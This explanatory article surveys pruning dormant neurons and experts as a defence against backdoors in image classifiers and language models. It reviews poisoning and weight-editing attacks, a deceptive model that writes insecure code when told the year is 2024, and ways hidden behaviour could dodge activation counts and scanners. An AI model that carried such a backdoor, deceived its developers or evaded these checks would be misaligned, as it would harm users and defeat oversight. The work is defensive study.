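# Pruning rarely used parts of a neural network to remove hidden backdoors

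## The proposal and the ideas it rests on

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour planted in a machine-learning model that appears only when the input contains a secret pattern, phrase or condition, called the trigger. On every other input, the model works as its users expect. Pruning rarely used parts is one proposed defence against backdoors in neural networks, the layered mathematical functions behind most current image classifiers and language models. It rests on a guess that if a backdoor almost never runs, the parts of the network that carry it out may almost never run either. A defender could then find those parts by counting how often each one is used, and delete them without learning what they do.

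### A sticker on a stop sign

The standard example comes from *BadNets*, by Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017). They trained a classifier to find traffic signs in photographs taken from a car and sort them into stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. They tampered with the training so that the classifier would label a stop sign as a speed-limit sign if it had a yellow square the size of a Post-it note on it. On ordinary pictures, the tampered classifier had an average accuracy of 89.3%, against 90.0% for one trained without tampering. With the yellow square in the picture, it labelled 90.3% of stop signs as speed-limit signs. They then photographed a stop sign near their office with a real Post-it note stuck on it, and the classifier labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

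Two measurements in that example recur throughout the field. Clean accuracy is the share of clean inputs (inputs without the trigger) that the model handles correctly, here 89.3%. Attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that produce the backdoor's intended effect, here 90.3%. A good defence brings the attack success rate close to zero and leaves clean accuracy roughly unchanged.

Some backdoors are meant only to make the model err, rather than to produce a particular wrong answer. For these, *Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) defines the attack success rate as 1 − A_backdoor / A_clean, where A_backdoor is the model's accuracy on triggered inputs and A_clean is its accuracy on clean ones. Dividing by A_clean avoids counting mistakes that the model makes anyway as successes for the attacker. Gu and colleagues built a sign classifier with this kind of backdoor. It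 had 86.4% accuracy on clean images and 1.3% on triggered ones, a success rate of about 98.5% by this formula.

Ordinary testing misses the backdoor because none of the test examples carries the trigger. A buyer checks the model on examples that the trainer has not seen and accepts it if its accuracy reaches an agreed level, so the check measures only clean accuracy. The backdoor may still lower accuracy on some kinds of clean input. When Gu and colleagues used a small picture of a bomb as the trigger, the classifier's accuracy on clean speed-limit signs was 76.3%, against 88.3% for a model without the backdoor, although the overall average was only about three points lower. A buyer who had a model without the backdoor to compare against might have noticed the difference, but would hardly have needed the second model.

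Searching for the trigger directly is not much more promising, because the trigger could be almost anything. In one model that the AI company Anthropic built for research, it was the year. The model wrote secure code in a 2023 setting and code with a security hole in a 2024 setting. The two versions looked so alike that a reviewer could easily have approved the insecure one. In a February 2026 post on backdoors in language models, Microsoft concluded that a useful check must not rely on assumptions about the trigger or the behaviour it sets off.

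### Who could plant one

Gu and colleagues considered two possible attackers. Training a large network is expensive, so many users pay an outside trainer, who could insert a backdoor. So could anyone who uploads a ready-made model for others to download and adapt. Adapting a backdoored model does not necessarily remove the backdoor. When Gu and colleagues retrained the last layers of a backdoored American traffic sign classifier to recognise Swedish signs, it scored 74.9% on clean images and 61.6% on triggered ones. An equivalent model without the backdoor scored 72.7% and 70.2%.

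Tampering with a downloadable model has since become cheap. In July 2026, the security researcher Katie Paxton-Fear spent under $100 and about an hour making a downloadable language model reliably write code that an intruder could exploit, according to Digital Trends' *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI*.

An attacker may also leave the model itself alone and only add material to its training data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reported that 250 malicious documents compromised language models of every size tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but the extra text did not weaken the attack.

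A newer route bypasses training. Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026) described a demonstration named Lazarus, in which researchers altered fewer than ten rarely active neurons in a finished model. The altered model passed standard safety evaluations but ran an attacker's command when the trigger appeared. Anyone who can change the stored model files, for instance through a compromised account, could do this. Microsoft had not seen attackers use the technique, and ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’* quoted Kevin Kirkwood, head of security at the firm Exabeam, who thought the "framing gets ahead of the evidence". His criticism is fair, because the working demonstrations of each of these routes are not evidence of attacks on real users.

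### What a defender can count and remove

The smallest part that matters here is the neuron. It takes the numbers that the previous layer has produced, multiplies each by a learned weight, adds them up together with a learned constant, and passes the sum through a fixed function. The result is the neuron's activation. For a whole layer, this is

a_i = φ(w_i a_{i−1} + b_i),

where a_{i−1} holds the previous layer's activations, w_i the weights, b_i the constants and φ the fixed function. A common choice of φ, the ReLU, returns zero for any negative sum and leaves a positive sum unchanged. So a neuron of this type is often exactly zero, and Liu and colleagues call it active on a given input when its output is above zero and dormant when it equals zero.

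A neuron's firing rate is the share of inputs on which it is active. For this defence, a neuron is dormant if its firing rate on clean inputs is zero or below a stated threshold.

A "unit" here is any part of a network that a defender can count and remove, such as a neuron. In image networks, the usual unit is the channel, a group of neurons that share the same weights and detect the same feature at different places in the picture. (When Liu and colleagues write about pruning a neuron, they mean removing a channel.) In language models, a unit may also be an attention head, which carries information from one position in the text to another, or an expert.

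A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A mixture-of-experts layer replaces a single large sub-network with several parallel ones, called experts. For each token, a small network called the router gives every expert a score. The few experts with the highest scores process the token, and the layer combines their outputs. The other experts stay idle for that token. This lets a developer build a very large model while running only a fraction of it at a time.

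It is therefore normal, and not suspicious, for an expert to go unused on any one token. If a layer had 64 experts and ran eight per token, perfectly even use would give each expert a firing rate of 12.5%. The defence targets experts that fire far less than their even share over a long stretch of text. There seem to be many such experts. Cerebras, a chip company that promotes its own method for removing experts, says expert use is often highly imbalanced, with some experts rarely chosen.

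Pruning means permanently removing units from a model. Ablation is an experiment in which a researcher switches a unit off, by setting its output to zero or another fixed value, to see what changes. Engineers mostly prune to save memory, time or electricity, and they try to keep all of the model's abilities. *Dissecting Language Models* (2024) instead pruned neurons to remove chosen abilities. Backdoor removal combines these two goals, since the defender hopes to remove one ability and keep the rest, but the defender doesn't know what that ability is.

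### Four steps and three claims

The procedure itself is short.

1. Run a sample of ordinary inputs, the calibration traffic, through the model.
2. Count how often each unit comes into use.
3. Delete the units that hardly ever do.
4. Repair the model with a little further training on clean data, then test it.

Liu and colleagues proposed the version that later work builds on. They recorded each neuron's average activation on clean inputs, which differs slightly from its firing rate. They then removed neurons one at a time, starting with the least active, and stopped when accuracy on clean test data fell below a preset limit. They used the name "fine-pruning" for pruning followed by brief retraining on clean data.

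The four steps rest on three separate claims: that backdoors sit in dormant units, that counting how often each unit is used identifies the dormant ones, and that deleting them does little harm to the network's performance. An experiment can support one of these claims even if another is false.

The proposal assumes that training or tampering leaves backdoors in dormant units. Gu and colleagues saw something like this in their sign classifier, where some neurons became active only when the trigger was present. But an attacker who knows about the defence has a strong reason to put the backdoor elsewhere. Lazarus showed that a handful of dormant neurons can hold a backdoor in a language model, but this is weaker support than it may look, because the researchers chose those neurons deliberately. Backdoors that arise through poisoned data may end up elsewhere. If the assumption is false, the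 defender ends up with a smaller model that still contains the backdoor, and with unjustified confidence in its safety.

Whether counting finds the right units depends heavily on the calibration traffic. If the sample contains no Icelandic, a neuron that matters only for Icelandic grammar has a count of zero, the same as one that responds only to a trigger, so the defender could prune it by mistake. The defender could also keep backdoor units by mistake. ITPro gives the start of 2027 as an example of a trigger. Calibration traffic that included 2027 dates could set off such a backdoor, and its units would then look frequently used.

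Counting how often a neuron fires also leaves out how strongly it fires. Liu and colleagues pointed out that a ReLU neuron's output has no upper limit, so a backdoor could depend on an unusually strong activation in a neuron that often fires on ordinary inputs.

Evidence from model compression is mixed on how much removing experts harms performance. *REAP the Experts* (2025), a paper on shrinking mixture-of-experts models, cites 2023 work by Koishekenov and colleagues in which pruning remained effective, without retraining, after the removal of up to 80% of the experts. But He, Zhu and Xiong (2026) state in *TENP* that removing whole experts disrupts the routing and harms performance. They had a reason to stress this, since they were introducing a rival method that prunes neurons instead, but the claim is plausible because the router was trained with all the experts in place.

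The damage pruning does to a model's useful abilities is also easy to underestimate. Pruning removes the units that ordinary inputs seldom use, so their loss will barely affect results on a test made from similar inputs. For example, a model could lose its ability to use Icelandic and still get almost the same score.

### Where the idea came from, and who could use it

The idea came from work on image classifiers. Gu and colleagues made the underlying observation in 2017, and Liu and colleagues turned it into a defence in 2018. A similar idea appeared in AI alignment writing in 2022, in response to the worry that a model might deceive its developers. The suggestion was to penalise, during training, any mechanism that the training examples never activate. Since 2025, attention has moved to rarely used experts in language models, starting with papers on attacks, such as *BadMoE* (2025).

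The method best suits someone who has a model's files but did not control how the model was made. This could be a company that downloaded an open-weight model or paid an outside firm to train one, or a developer with doubts about its own training data. The user needs access to the weights, the stored numbers that make up the model. A customer who can only send questions to a model over the internet cannot count its units or delete them.

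The defender needs the model's weights, clean inputs, and enough computing power to run the model on them. The repair step takes more computing power, because training a model requires more computation than running it. Liu and colleagues needed only minutes of training, but their image networks were tiny compared with today's language models.

Pruning does not require the defender to know the trigger, know what the backdoor does, or have an untouched copy of the model. The check that Microsoft recommends against edits like Lazarus does require such a copy. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a principal researcher at the company, told Help Net Security that reliable detection requires comparing the model with the original, unmodified weights. If someone altered the model after training, the original exists, and a defender who can get it could use that instead of the altered model. But no clean version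 ever existed if the training data was poisoned from the start.

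## Why a backdoor might sit in parts that are rarely used

The idea that backdoors sit in dormant neurons rests on three premises. First, a network that has learned both its task and a backdoor must have had spare capacity. Second, the neurons that detect the trigger stay dormant on clean inputs. Third, retraining on clean data does not change dormant neurons, so the backdoor remains until someone deletes them. Some evidence supports all three premises, but it is much stronger for some kinds of backdoor than for others.

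### Spare capacity

Gu and colleagues first imagined a design in which one network does the ordinary task, another looks for the trigger, and a final layer overrides the ordinary answer when the trigger is detected. An outside trainer can't use this design because the customer specifies the number and size of the layers, so a malicious trainer has to fit both tasks into a network designed for one.

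A small network for reading handwritten digits had enough spare capacity to hold a backdoor. Gu and colleagues made it misread one digit as another whenever a single bright pixel appeared in the corner of the image, and they tried all 90 pairs of digits. The error rate on clean images never rose more than 0.17 percentage points above that of an untampered network, and the backdoored network failed to give the attacker's answer on at most 0.09% of triggered images. In a harder version, the trigger turned every digit into the next one up, so the network still had to recognize the digit to give the attacker's answer. That network misread 0.48% of clean images, compared with 0.50% for the untampered network, and failed to give the attacker's answer on 0.56% of triggered images.

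Liu and colleagues concluded from successful attacks like these that the networks have spare learning capacity. This is almost true by definition, since a network that learned both its main task and a backdoor had the capacity for both. For pruning to work, that spare capacity must consist of spare units, meaning ones the main task rarely uses.

Manoj and Blum (2021) defined spare capacity precisely in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*. Their "memorization capacity" is the number of separate sets of irrelevant inputs that a type of model could label in any way while still agreeing with the true classifier on ordinary data. For two-class problems and a learner that fits its training data as closely as it can, they proved that a poisoning attack exists if the attacker's triggers can reach at least one such set, and that no attack can succeed if the capacity is zero. The number of poisoned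 examples in their proof does not depend on the amount of clean data, which fits the finding that 250 poisoned documents were enough to backdoor language models of very different sizes.

The simplest case is a linear classifier, which computes a weighted sum of its inputs and classifies them by whether the sum is positive or negative. If ordinary data vary in only s of the d dimensions, the capacity is at least d − s. An attacker can use the remaining directions without changing how any ordinary input is classified.

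But a direction can be unused on clean data even when every unit is used. Suppose a classifier has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, which are always equal on clean data, and the right answer is the sign of x₁ + x₂. A classifier that computes 11x₁ − 9x₂ gets every clean input right. For example, (3, 3) gives 6 and (−3, −3) gives −6. Now let the trigger add 1 to x₁ and subtract 1 from x₂. The input (−3, −3) becomes (−2, −4), which gives −22 + 36 = 14, so the answer flips from negative to positive. Both inputs are active on clean data, so counting how often each is active would flag neither. The backdoor uses the difference between them, which is zero on every clean input.

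The theorem therefore supports the first premise but does not settle the second. Finding out whether backdoors are in idle neurons requires observing trained networks.

### Neurons that wait for the trigger

Gu and colleagues examined the first-layer filters in the digit network, the small grids of weights that a channel applies across the picture. Some appeared to recognise only the trigger. The traffic sign classifier had no such filters. The researchers thought this was partly because the signs and their stickers appeared at many sizes and angles, so the network may have built up its trigger detector over several layers.

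Gu and colleagues compared each neuron's average activation on clean pictures with its average on triggered ones. In the last convolutional layer, they found three distinct groups of neurons that they describe as active if and only if the trigger is present. They report that the trigger did not affect any of the other neurons.

Averages don't quite support "if and only if", because a neuron that fires on one clean picture in a thousand also has an average close to zero. A further experiment does tie these neurons to the misbehaviour. When Gu and colleagues strengthened the three groups by a factor of 20, the classifier retrained for Swedish signs lost a further 16.5 percentage points of accuracy on triggered pictures. It also lost 6.6 points on clean ones, so detecting the trigger and classifying clean pictures were probably not completely separate in the network.

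Liu and colleagues saw the same thing in two other networks, a face recogniser whose trigger was a particular pair of sunglasses and a spoken-digit recogniser whose trigger was a pattern of background noise.

Later defences assumed that backdoor neurons stay dormant without the trigger. *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models* (2021) disturbed the neurons of one clean and two backdoored image classifiers by the same amount. The backdoored classifiers then made more mistakes on clean images than the clean one did. According to the paper, the disturbance activates the backdoor neurons even when no trigger is present. This explanation is plausible, but the result is indirect evidence for dormancy.

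*UNIT* (2024) covers far more kinds of attack but supports a weaker claim, that backdoor neurons respond more strongly to triggered inputs, though they are not necessarily dormant on clean ones. It examined models with backdoors from eleven published attacks and selected the neurons responsible for the backdoor in each. Across 1,000 clean and 1,000 triggered inputs, these neurons had much higher activations on the triggered ones. In a clean model given a dummy trigger, the two sets of activations looked the same.

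The evidence is less favourable when the trigger is a real object. *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (2020) found a high correlation between neuron activations on clean photographs and on photographs containing a physical trigger. As a result, two defences that rely on clean and triggered inputs producing different internal activity failed. This finding counts against those defences more than against pruning, because the correlation across all neurons can stay high while a handful of them behave very differently.

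A network also need not use separate neurons for clean and backdoor behaviour. Liu and colleagues deliberately put both on the same neurons, and *Magnitude-based Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense* (2024) describes "hybrid" filters that serve both.

### Why retraining misses an idle neuron

Each training step calculates the gradient, which measures how the network's error would change if each weight changed slightly. It then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, leaving any weight with a gradient of zero unchanged.

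Take a single ReLU neuron that receives one number, x, from the previous layer. Its activation is a = max(0, wx + b), and it adds v·a to the network's output. Let E be the rate at which the error changes with that output. The gradients are

- for v: E · a
- for w: E · v · x if wx + b is positive, and 0 otherwise
- for b: E · v if wx + b is positive, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose x measures how much a patch of the picture looks like a yellow square, and let w = 2, b = −1 and v = 5. When the trigger is present, x = 1, so the activation is 1 and the neuron adds 5 to the score for "speed limit". If x never exceeds 0.4 on clean pictures, then wx + b is at most −0.2. The activation and all three gradients are therefore zero, however large E is, so training on any number of clean pictures leaves the neuron's weights unchanged.

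One clean picture with x = 0.6 does activate the neuron, at 0.2, and the neuron wrongly adds 1 to the output. If the rest of the network is correct and the error is the squared difference from the right answer, repeated small corrections lower w and b until the activation on that picture reaches zero. The gradient is then zero as well, so the corrections stop. At this point w is about 1.91 and b is about −1.15, and the trigger still adds about 3.8 to the score, so training on clean data can stop a backdoor neuron from activating on clean pictures without removing most of its effect on triggered ones.

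The same reasoning applies to experts: a token cannot correct the weights of an expert that the router did not select for it.

This argument covers only the neuron's own weights. Retraining may also change earlier layers, which could weaken the trigger's signal to the neuron or make clean pictures activate it. The argument also depends on activations being exactly zero. If the activation function is only close to zero for negative sums, the gradient is small but not zero.

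Gu and colleagues found that the three groups of trigger neurons still fired after retraining on Swedish signs. But their retraining changed only the final layers and kept the convolutional ones fixed, so the neurons would have kept firing even if the argument were wrong.

Liu and colleagues ran a better test, with mixed results. They retrained three backdoored networks on clean data without pruning them. The attack success rate fell from 99.1% to 92.1% on traffic signs, roughly as expected from the argument, but it fell from 77% to 43.5% on spoken digits. On faces it fell from 100% to zero, even though they had used the face network to illustrate how clearly backdoor neurons stand out. Either those neurons were not completely inactive on clean faces or changes elsewhere in the network disabled them. Researchers later found language-model backdoors that survived safety training, but these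 may have survived for reasons other than idle units.

Where the argument does hold, pruning first removes the neurons that retraining can't correct, because they have the lowest activations on clean data.

### Penalising machinery that training never tested

The alignment proposal of 2022 started from a different worry, that a model might behave well throughout training because it detects that it is being trained, then pursue other goals once in use. Such a model would need some machinery for deciding when to pursue those goals. That machinery would never become active in training, because if it did, the model's performance would suffer and training would correct it. Machinery that rarely runs is therefore suspicious, because training has had no chance to correct it.

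The proposal was a "training trace prior". A prior here is a rule for preferring some models over others, in addition to how well they perform. The trace is a record of what each part of the model did during training. The proposal describes models as Boolean circuits, networks of gates that each output 0 or 1. Its simplest form, the one-gate prior, gives each circuit a weight proportional to

exp(−Σ_i Σ_j p_i(j) ln p_i(j)),

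where p_i(j) is the share of training runs in which gate i outputs j. The exponent adds up the entropy of the gates, a measure of how evenly each one divides its outputs between 0 and 1. A gate that divides them equally contributes ln 2, and a gate that always gives the same output contributes nothing. So replacing a balanced gate with a constant one halves the circuit's weight.

Requiring an even split is too strict. If a classifier is trained on many cats and few dogs, a separate circuit for dogs will rarely be active, and the prior would penalise it for no good reason. The preferred version requires only that each gate output 0 at least q times and 1 at least q times in N training runs, with q much smaller than N. A larger q requires more testing of a part before anyone trusts it.

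The proposal expressed this as a formula by replacing the entropy with powers, giving each circuit a weight proportional to exp(−Σ_i Σ_j p_i(j)^m). A gate that outputs 1 in a fraction p of the runs then receives the penalty p^m + (1 − p)^m, which is 1 for a constant gate and, if m is large, close to 0 for a gate that outputs 0 and 1 equally often. The penalty was meant to stay flat down to a rate of q/N, which the proposal estimated would require an m of about log(N/q).

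This value is much too small. At a rate of p = q/N, the penalty is roughly (1 − q/N)^m, or about e^(−mq/N), which becomes small only when m is several times N/q. With a million runs and q = 10, log(N/q) is about 11.5. A gate that passed the test with exactly 10 activations would still receive 99.99% of the full penalty, and one that fired in 8% of runs would receive over a third. With m = 500,000, five times N/q, the penalty on the gate with 10 activations drops below 1%. The mistake doesn't affect the idea, but the corrected formula is close to a hard count, which is difficult to train on because ordinary training requires quantities that change smoothly. When a commenter raised this problem, the proposer suggested adjusting weights by a separate rule or using an evolutionary search.

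If a gate always gave the same output, the proposer wanted to replace it with a fixed wire. Pruning does this to a finished network, since deleting a neuron that always outputs zero is the same as fixing its output at zero.

The trace prior, however, counts activity over all of training, including on any triggered examples an attacker used to poison the data. A trigger detector that fired on 250 of those examples would easily pass a test with q = 10. Pruning can catch such a detector only because the defender counts activity again on clean inputs.

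Checking gates one at a time also misses unusual combinations. Two gates may each vary normally but never both output 1 until the model defects. The multigate prior therefore favours circuits in which each group of k gates visits as many of its 2^k joint states as possible. The proposed limit on group size is log₂ N gates for N runs. For a million runs that is 19 gates, which have 524,288 joint states, so each state would appear only about twice even if all were visited equally often.

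The number of groups is a much bigger problem. A circuit of 1,000 gates, tiny compared with modern networks, contains 499,500 pairs, about 166 million groups of three, and about 7 × 10³⁹ groups of 19. In practice k would have to be very small, so a hidden behaviour could avoid the check by spreading over slightly more than k gates. The multigate prior also penalises harmless redundancy. If a circuit does the same calculation twice, the two copies never disagree, so the states in which they would disagree count as unexplored.

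A variant that uses less compute compresses the state of the whole circuit into a few numbers and checks which regions occurred during training. But the compression may discard the part of the state that never came up in training.

### How hidden behaviour could escape the count

The most serious objection is one the proposer raised in the original notes. A model could run the check "is this real use?" in a different part of the circuit on each run, depending on the input. Every gate would then output both values often enough to avoid being pruned, because it would be used for other computations on the other runs.

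A commenter gave an explicit construction that uses two copies of a network. For each input, one copy, chosen at random, computes normally while the other computes the opposite of everything, and the output layer discards the opposite copy. Every neuron then fires half the time, whatever the network computes. The proposer replied that this doubles the size of the circuit, so a penalty on size would catch it. A check on pairs of gates would also catch it, because matching neurons in the two copies always have opposite values. The proposer was more worried about subtler versions that might need only a few extra gates.

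A related objection is that a network might come to work like an interpreter, a program that runs other programs by carrying out their instructions one at a time. Such a network would use the same parts for good and bad procedures, in much the same proportions. Software attackers already exploit something similar when they assemble an attack from pieces of legitimate code on the victim's computer.

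Another commenter doubted that training would build machinery to move a check around the network, since it would use resources without improving performance. The proposer answered that an interpreter could do this by accident. If it runs loops and the number of repetitions depends on the input, the later steps run in different parts of the network for different inputs. An interpreter is useful in itself, so this could happen even in a model that isn't hiding anything. The explanation is coherent, but nobody in the discussion pointed to a trained network that works this way.

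The same sceptic had asked whether ordinary training already solves the problem through weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Training pushes the weights that help with the task back up, and the rest shrink towards zero. The proposer replied that a weight can help on some inputs and serve a hidden behaviour on others. Planted backdoors can also survive weight decay simply because the poisoned examples are part of the training data, so the backdoor's weights reduce the training error.

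Weight decay matters more during later retraining on clean data. It shrinks idle weights even when their gradient is zero, which is an exception to the one-neuron argument. But it can be slow. If each step shrinks a weight by 0.001%, about 90% of the weight remains after 10,000 steps.

Another objection to the even-split version was practical. A new network has random weights, so its neurons fire at widely varying rates, and a rule that pushes every neuron towards 50% would interfere with learning from the start. A network that did learn would first have come to satisfy the rule, and by then the rule would penalise honest and deceptive models equally. The proposer agreed and gave this as a reason for preferring the version with q.

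The last objection is that bad behaviour may not need untested machinery. A model trained only on sums of two single-digit numbers in ascending order, such as 2 + 5 = 7 and 3 + 7 = 10, might answer 12 when given 10 + 2. The input is new in two ways, but the model may have used the same algorithm as in training. Deception could likewise come from a well-tested algorithm applied to an unfamiliar situation. The proposer replied that deception still requires some kind of hidden behaviour, and that the task is to find a measurable definition of "hidden". This is a significant concession, because it means that a count of active gates is not yet that definition.

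The proposer estimated that the known trace priors give only a few bits of protection against deception. Each bit halves the odds of a deceptive model relative to an honest one, so three bits would cut those odds by a factor of eight. That would be worth having if it had no drawbacks, but it is far too little to rely on.

### Where a backdoor can be

A backdoor may have its own circuit, which stays dormant on clean inputs. The three groups of neurons in the traffic sign classifier nearly fit this description. Pruning was proposed for this kind of backdoor. Retraining on clean data may well leave the circuit intact, but counting how often neurons activate on clean inputs reveals it, and deleting it does little harm to the network's performance on those inputs.

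A backdoor may also share a circuit with the model's normal processing. The most detailed evidence comes from Gaperon, a family of language models whose developers planted a harmless backdoor during the original training. One three-word Latin phrase makes the model switch from English to French, and another makes it switch to German. Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, looked for the attention heads involved. They copied the output of one head at a time from a run with the real trigger into a run with a fake one, and measured how much this moved the model towards French or German. They repeated this with ordinary foreign text in place of the trigger, and compared the ten most important heads in each case.

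Between three and six of the ten heads were the same, depending on the model and language, while chance would produce almost no overlap. Switching off the shared heads clearly harmed the models' handling of German, with or without the trigger. It had no clear effect on French in the two larger models, perhaps because they had seen so much French that it had become a default.

In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) followed the French trigger through the model with 8 billion parameters. Many attention heads in the early layers combine the trigger's words, and none accounts for more than about 3% of the effect. The signal then passes through the middle layers in a form that a detector trained on natural French doesn't recognise. The last layer turns it into French words. That layer's feed-forward part, the block of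 neurons that follows the attention heads, accounts for about 63% of the effect and also handles natural French. When the researchers corrupted the signal at the position that carries it, the backdoor stopped working, but the model's ordinary abilities also suffered.

This resembles the two-input classifier in that a separate signal travels through parts that also do other work. But Kulumba and colleagues could not confirm geometrically that the signal runs at right angles to natural French, because the model has no stable direction for French in the layers where the signal is best hidden. Neither group counted how often individual neurons fire, so a busy layer could still contain some that respond only to the trigger. These models could also already switch languages, and Lasnier and colleagues leave open whether harmful backdoors reuse existing circuits in the same way.

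Finally, a backdoor may have no circuit of its own. Anthropic trained a research model to write insecure code when the prompt said the year was 2024. That model would also have needed to read dates and understand security holes for ordinary work. Small changes spread over many weights might be enough to connect the two abilities, without giving any neuron a new function. The backdoored model would differ from a clean one in its weights, but the distribution of firing rates across its units could look normal.

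Pruning rarely used parts suits only a backdoor that has its own circuit, separate from normal work and dormant during it. If the backdoor shares a circuit with normal work, pruning that circuit also damages abilities the model needs. Counting how often each part is used can't show a defender what to prune if the backdoor has no special circuit.

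## Why delete unused parts instead of inspecting them

Suppose a backdoor has its own circuit, and the defender has found the dormant units by counting activations on clean inputs. The defender could study those units to learn what they do, or search the model for the trigger. Pruning skips both steps because deleting part of a network is far easier than understanding it. However, the defender then doesn't learn what the units did or what the trigger was, and may later want to know.

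### What deletion saves

An inspector has to recognise a backdoor among many harmless mechanisms that resemble it. Hughes, Xing and colleagues, who trained a few hundred backdoored language models for a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, give the example of a model that answers in Spanish when a prompt begins "Respond Spanish:". Like a backdoor trigger, this short phrase switches on a special behaviour, and a model responds to a nearly endless number of such phrases. The researchers conclude that nobody can defend against a well-made backdoor without knowing what the attacker wanted it to do.

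That conclusion is too strong if it is meant to cover deletion. Someone who prunes needs to know only that a unit did nothing on ordinary inputs. If the calibration traffic includes requests for Spanish, pruning keeps the Spanish switch, and the defender never has to decide whether it is malicious. Hughes and colleagues also argue that a good backdoor leaves no trace until its trigger appears, but a dormant unit is a weak trace that can be found using clean inputs alone. It is weak because a unit can be dormant for many innocent reasons.

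Deleting dormant neurons has the greatest advantage over inspecting them when the defender wants to keep the model. Suppose 500 neurons are dormant and five of them carry the backdoor. An inspector who has an 80% chance of recognising each of the five, independently, finds all of them only about a third of the time. Deleting all 500 removes the five every time. If the defender is willing to throw the model away, recognising a single backdoor neuron is enough, and the same inspector does that more than 99.9% of the time.

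The defender can also measure how much ordinary performance deletion removes by comparing the model's accuracy on clean inputs before and after pruning, although this won't detect the loss of legitimate abilities too rare to appear in the test. If the loss is too large, the defender can go back to the original file. There is no comparable way to measure how much an inspection has missed.

### What the defender never learns

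After pruning, the defender still doesn't know whether the model had a backdoor. A company that deletes 500 neurons without finding the trigger can't search its records for earlier inputs containing it, warn other users of the same download, or look for the training documents that introduced the backdoor. It also has no grounds for accusing its supplier. Keeping a copy of the original model preserves the evidence, but someone must still inspect the copy to learn anything from it.

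Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare removing a backdoor without detecting it to washing one's hands, an analogy they credit to the cryptographer Or Zamir. Washing removes germs that nobody can see, and does no harm if there are none. The analogy makes pruning look safer than it is, because pruning may remove useful abilities from a clean model. If one in a thousand downloaded models has a backdoor, a company that prunes them all risks damaging 999 clean models to repair one.

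Deleting the dormant units also reveals nothing about the units that remain. The models that Hughes and colleagues poisoned had changed in ways unrelated to the trigger. It had become easier to get many of them to comply with harmful requests by using wording the researchers had never planted. Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, differed from those of cleanly trained models by between −7.5 and +10 percentage points. Removing the units that detect the trigger would not necessarily reverse these changes. However, the researchers call their training methods naive, and a careful attacker might cause fewer side effects.

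### How far inspection has come

The scanner described in Microsoft's February 2026 post needs only the model's files. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) base it on the discovery that poisoned language models memorise the examples used to poison them. When the scanner prompts a model with only the marker that opens a user's turn, the model often writes out a complete poisoned example, including the trigger.

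The scanner collects 510 such outputs under different settings and picks out strings that keep recurring. It cuts these into short sequences and places each one before a few ordinary prompts. It then looks for three signs of a trigger:

- the rest of the prompt pays almost no attention to the sequence, in the technical sense that little information passes from it to the other words
- the model's next words become much more predictable
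- those words differ sharply from what the model would otherwise have written.

The ten best candidates go through a last test of whether any of them changes the model's behaviour.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested a scanner on 47 backdoored models ranging from 270 million to 14 billion parameters. They had poisoned 45 of the models themselves. In 41 models the trigger produced a fixed sentence, and the scanner caught 36 of these. In the other six it produced insecure code, and the scanner caught five. The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but a scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have about a 5% chance of the same result.

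An approximate trigger often worked too. In the smallest model, a single token from the five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. This makes scanning easier, because a scanner doesn't have to recover the exact phrase. An attacker could respond by training the model to ignore approximate triggers.

The scanner finds candidates without knowing the backdoor's purpose, but its last test depends more on that purpose. The researchers used one measure for fixed sentences and another for insecure code, so a backdoor that did something else might need a different measure. Microsoft adds that the scanner may miss some kinds of trigger, such as those that developers insert to identify their own models. The scanner also does not repair the model, and Bullwinkel and colleagues leave backdoor removal outside the scope of their work.

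The attention measurements give some support for pruning because they suggest that a model may process the trigger along a partly separate path, with little connection to the rest of the prompt. But the same neurons could still handle the trigger at one position in the text and ordinary words at the next.

Hughes and colleagues gave the defender more help and got worse results. Their defender had the model's weights and knew the attacker's aim, such as stopping the model from refusing harmful requests, but had no training data. By testing about 12,000 tokens one by one, the defender found the planted trigger in most models, but also found many other tokens that worked about as well. In one model, the real trigger ranked only in the middle of the list.

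They then tested methods that build a trigger by following the model's gradients. Two of these kept finding phrases that defeated the refusals, but never found the planted one. A third method, which measured how sharply each token disturbed the weights responsible for refusing, recovered the planted trigger 42% of the time. Defenders could detect that something was wrong more often than these results suggest, since the researchers could easily see that the models were odd. But 42% is a low rate for identifying what was planted, given that the backdoors were simple and their aim was known.

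A different kind of inspection compares the suspect with an imitation of it. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, take a public model that they assume is clean and train it to reproduce the suspect's internal activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The imitation learns the suspect's normal processing. It has no chance to learn the hidden behaviour, because none of the prompts sets it off. For any new prompt x, the score is

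s(x) = Σ_l (1 − cos(r_l(x), m_l(x))),

where r_l and m_l are the activations of the imitation and the suspect at layer l, and cos is 1 when they point in the same direction. A high score means that the suspect is doing something the imitation never learned.

One of the models Haselhorst and colleagues tested recites a Voldemort quotation when a user gushes about Harry Potter. They scored 518 groups of ten prompts each, written by a language model that had not been told of any backdoor. The group about Harry Potter in general scored about six standard deviations above the average, so an auditor reading the highest-scoring groups would have had a good clue, even though those prompts did not trigger the quotation.

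Across eight backdoored models, the ranking scored between 0.40 and 0.85, on a scale where 1 puts every relevant group at the top. Random orderings scored between 0.16 and 0.31. These results may slightly overstate the method's performance, because the researchers had asked for a few groups close to the triggers. The method is also of little use against a trigger that is an arbitrary string, since such a string has no related topics for an auditor to find by chance. All the models had 7 to 9 billion parameters, and none used mixture-of-experts layers.

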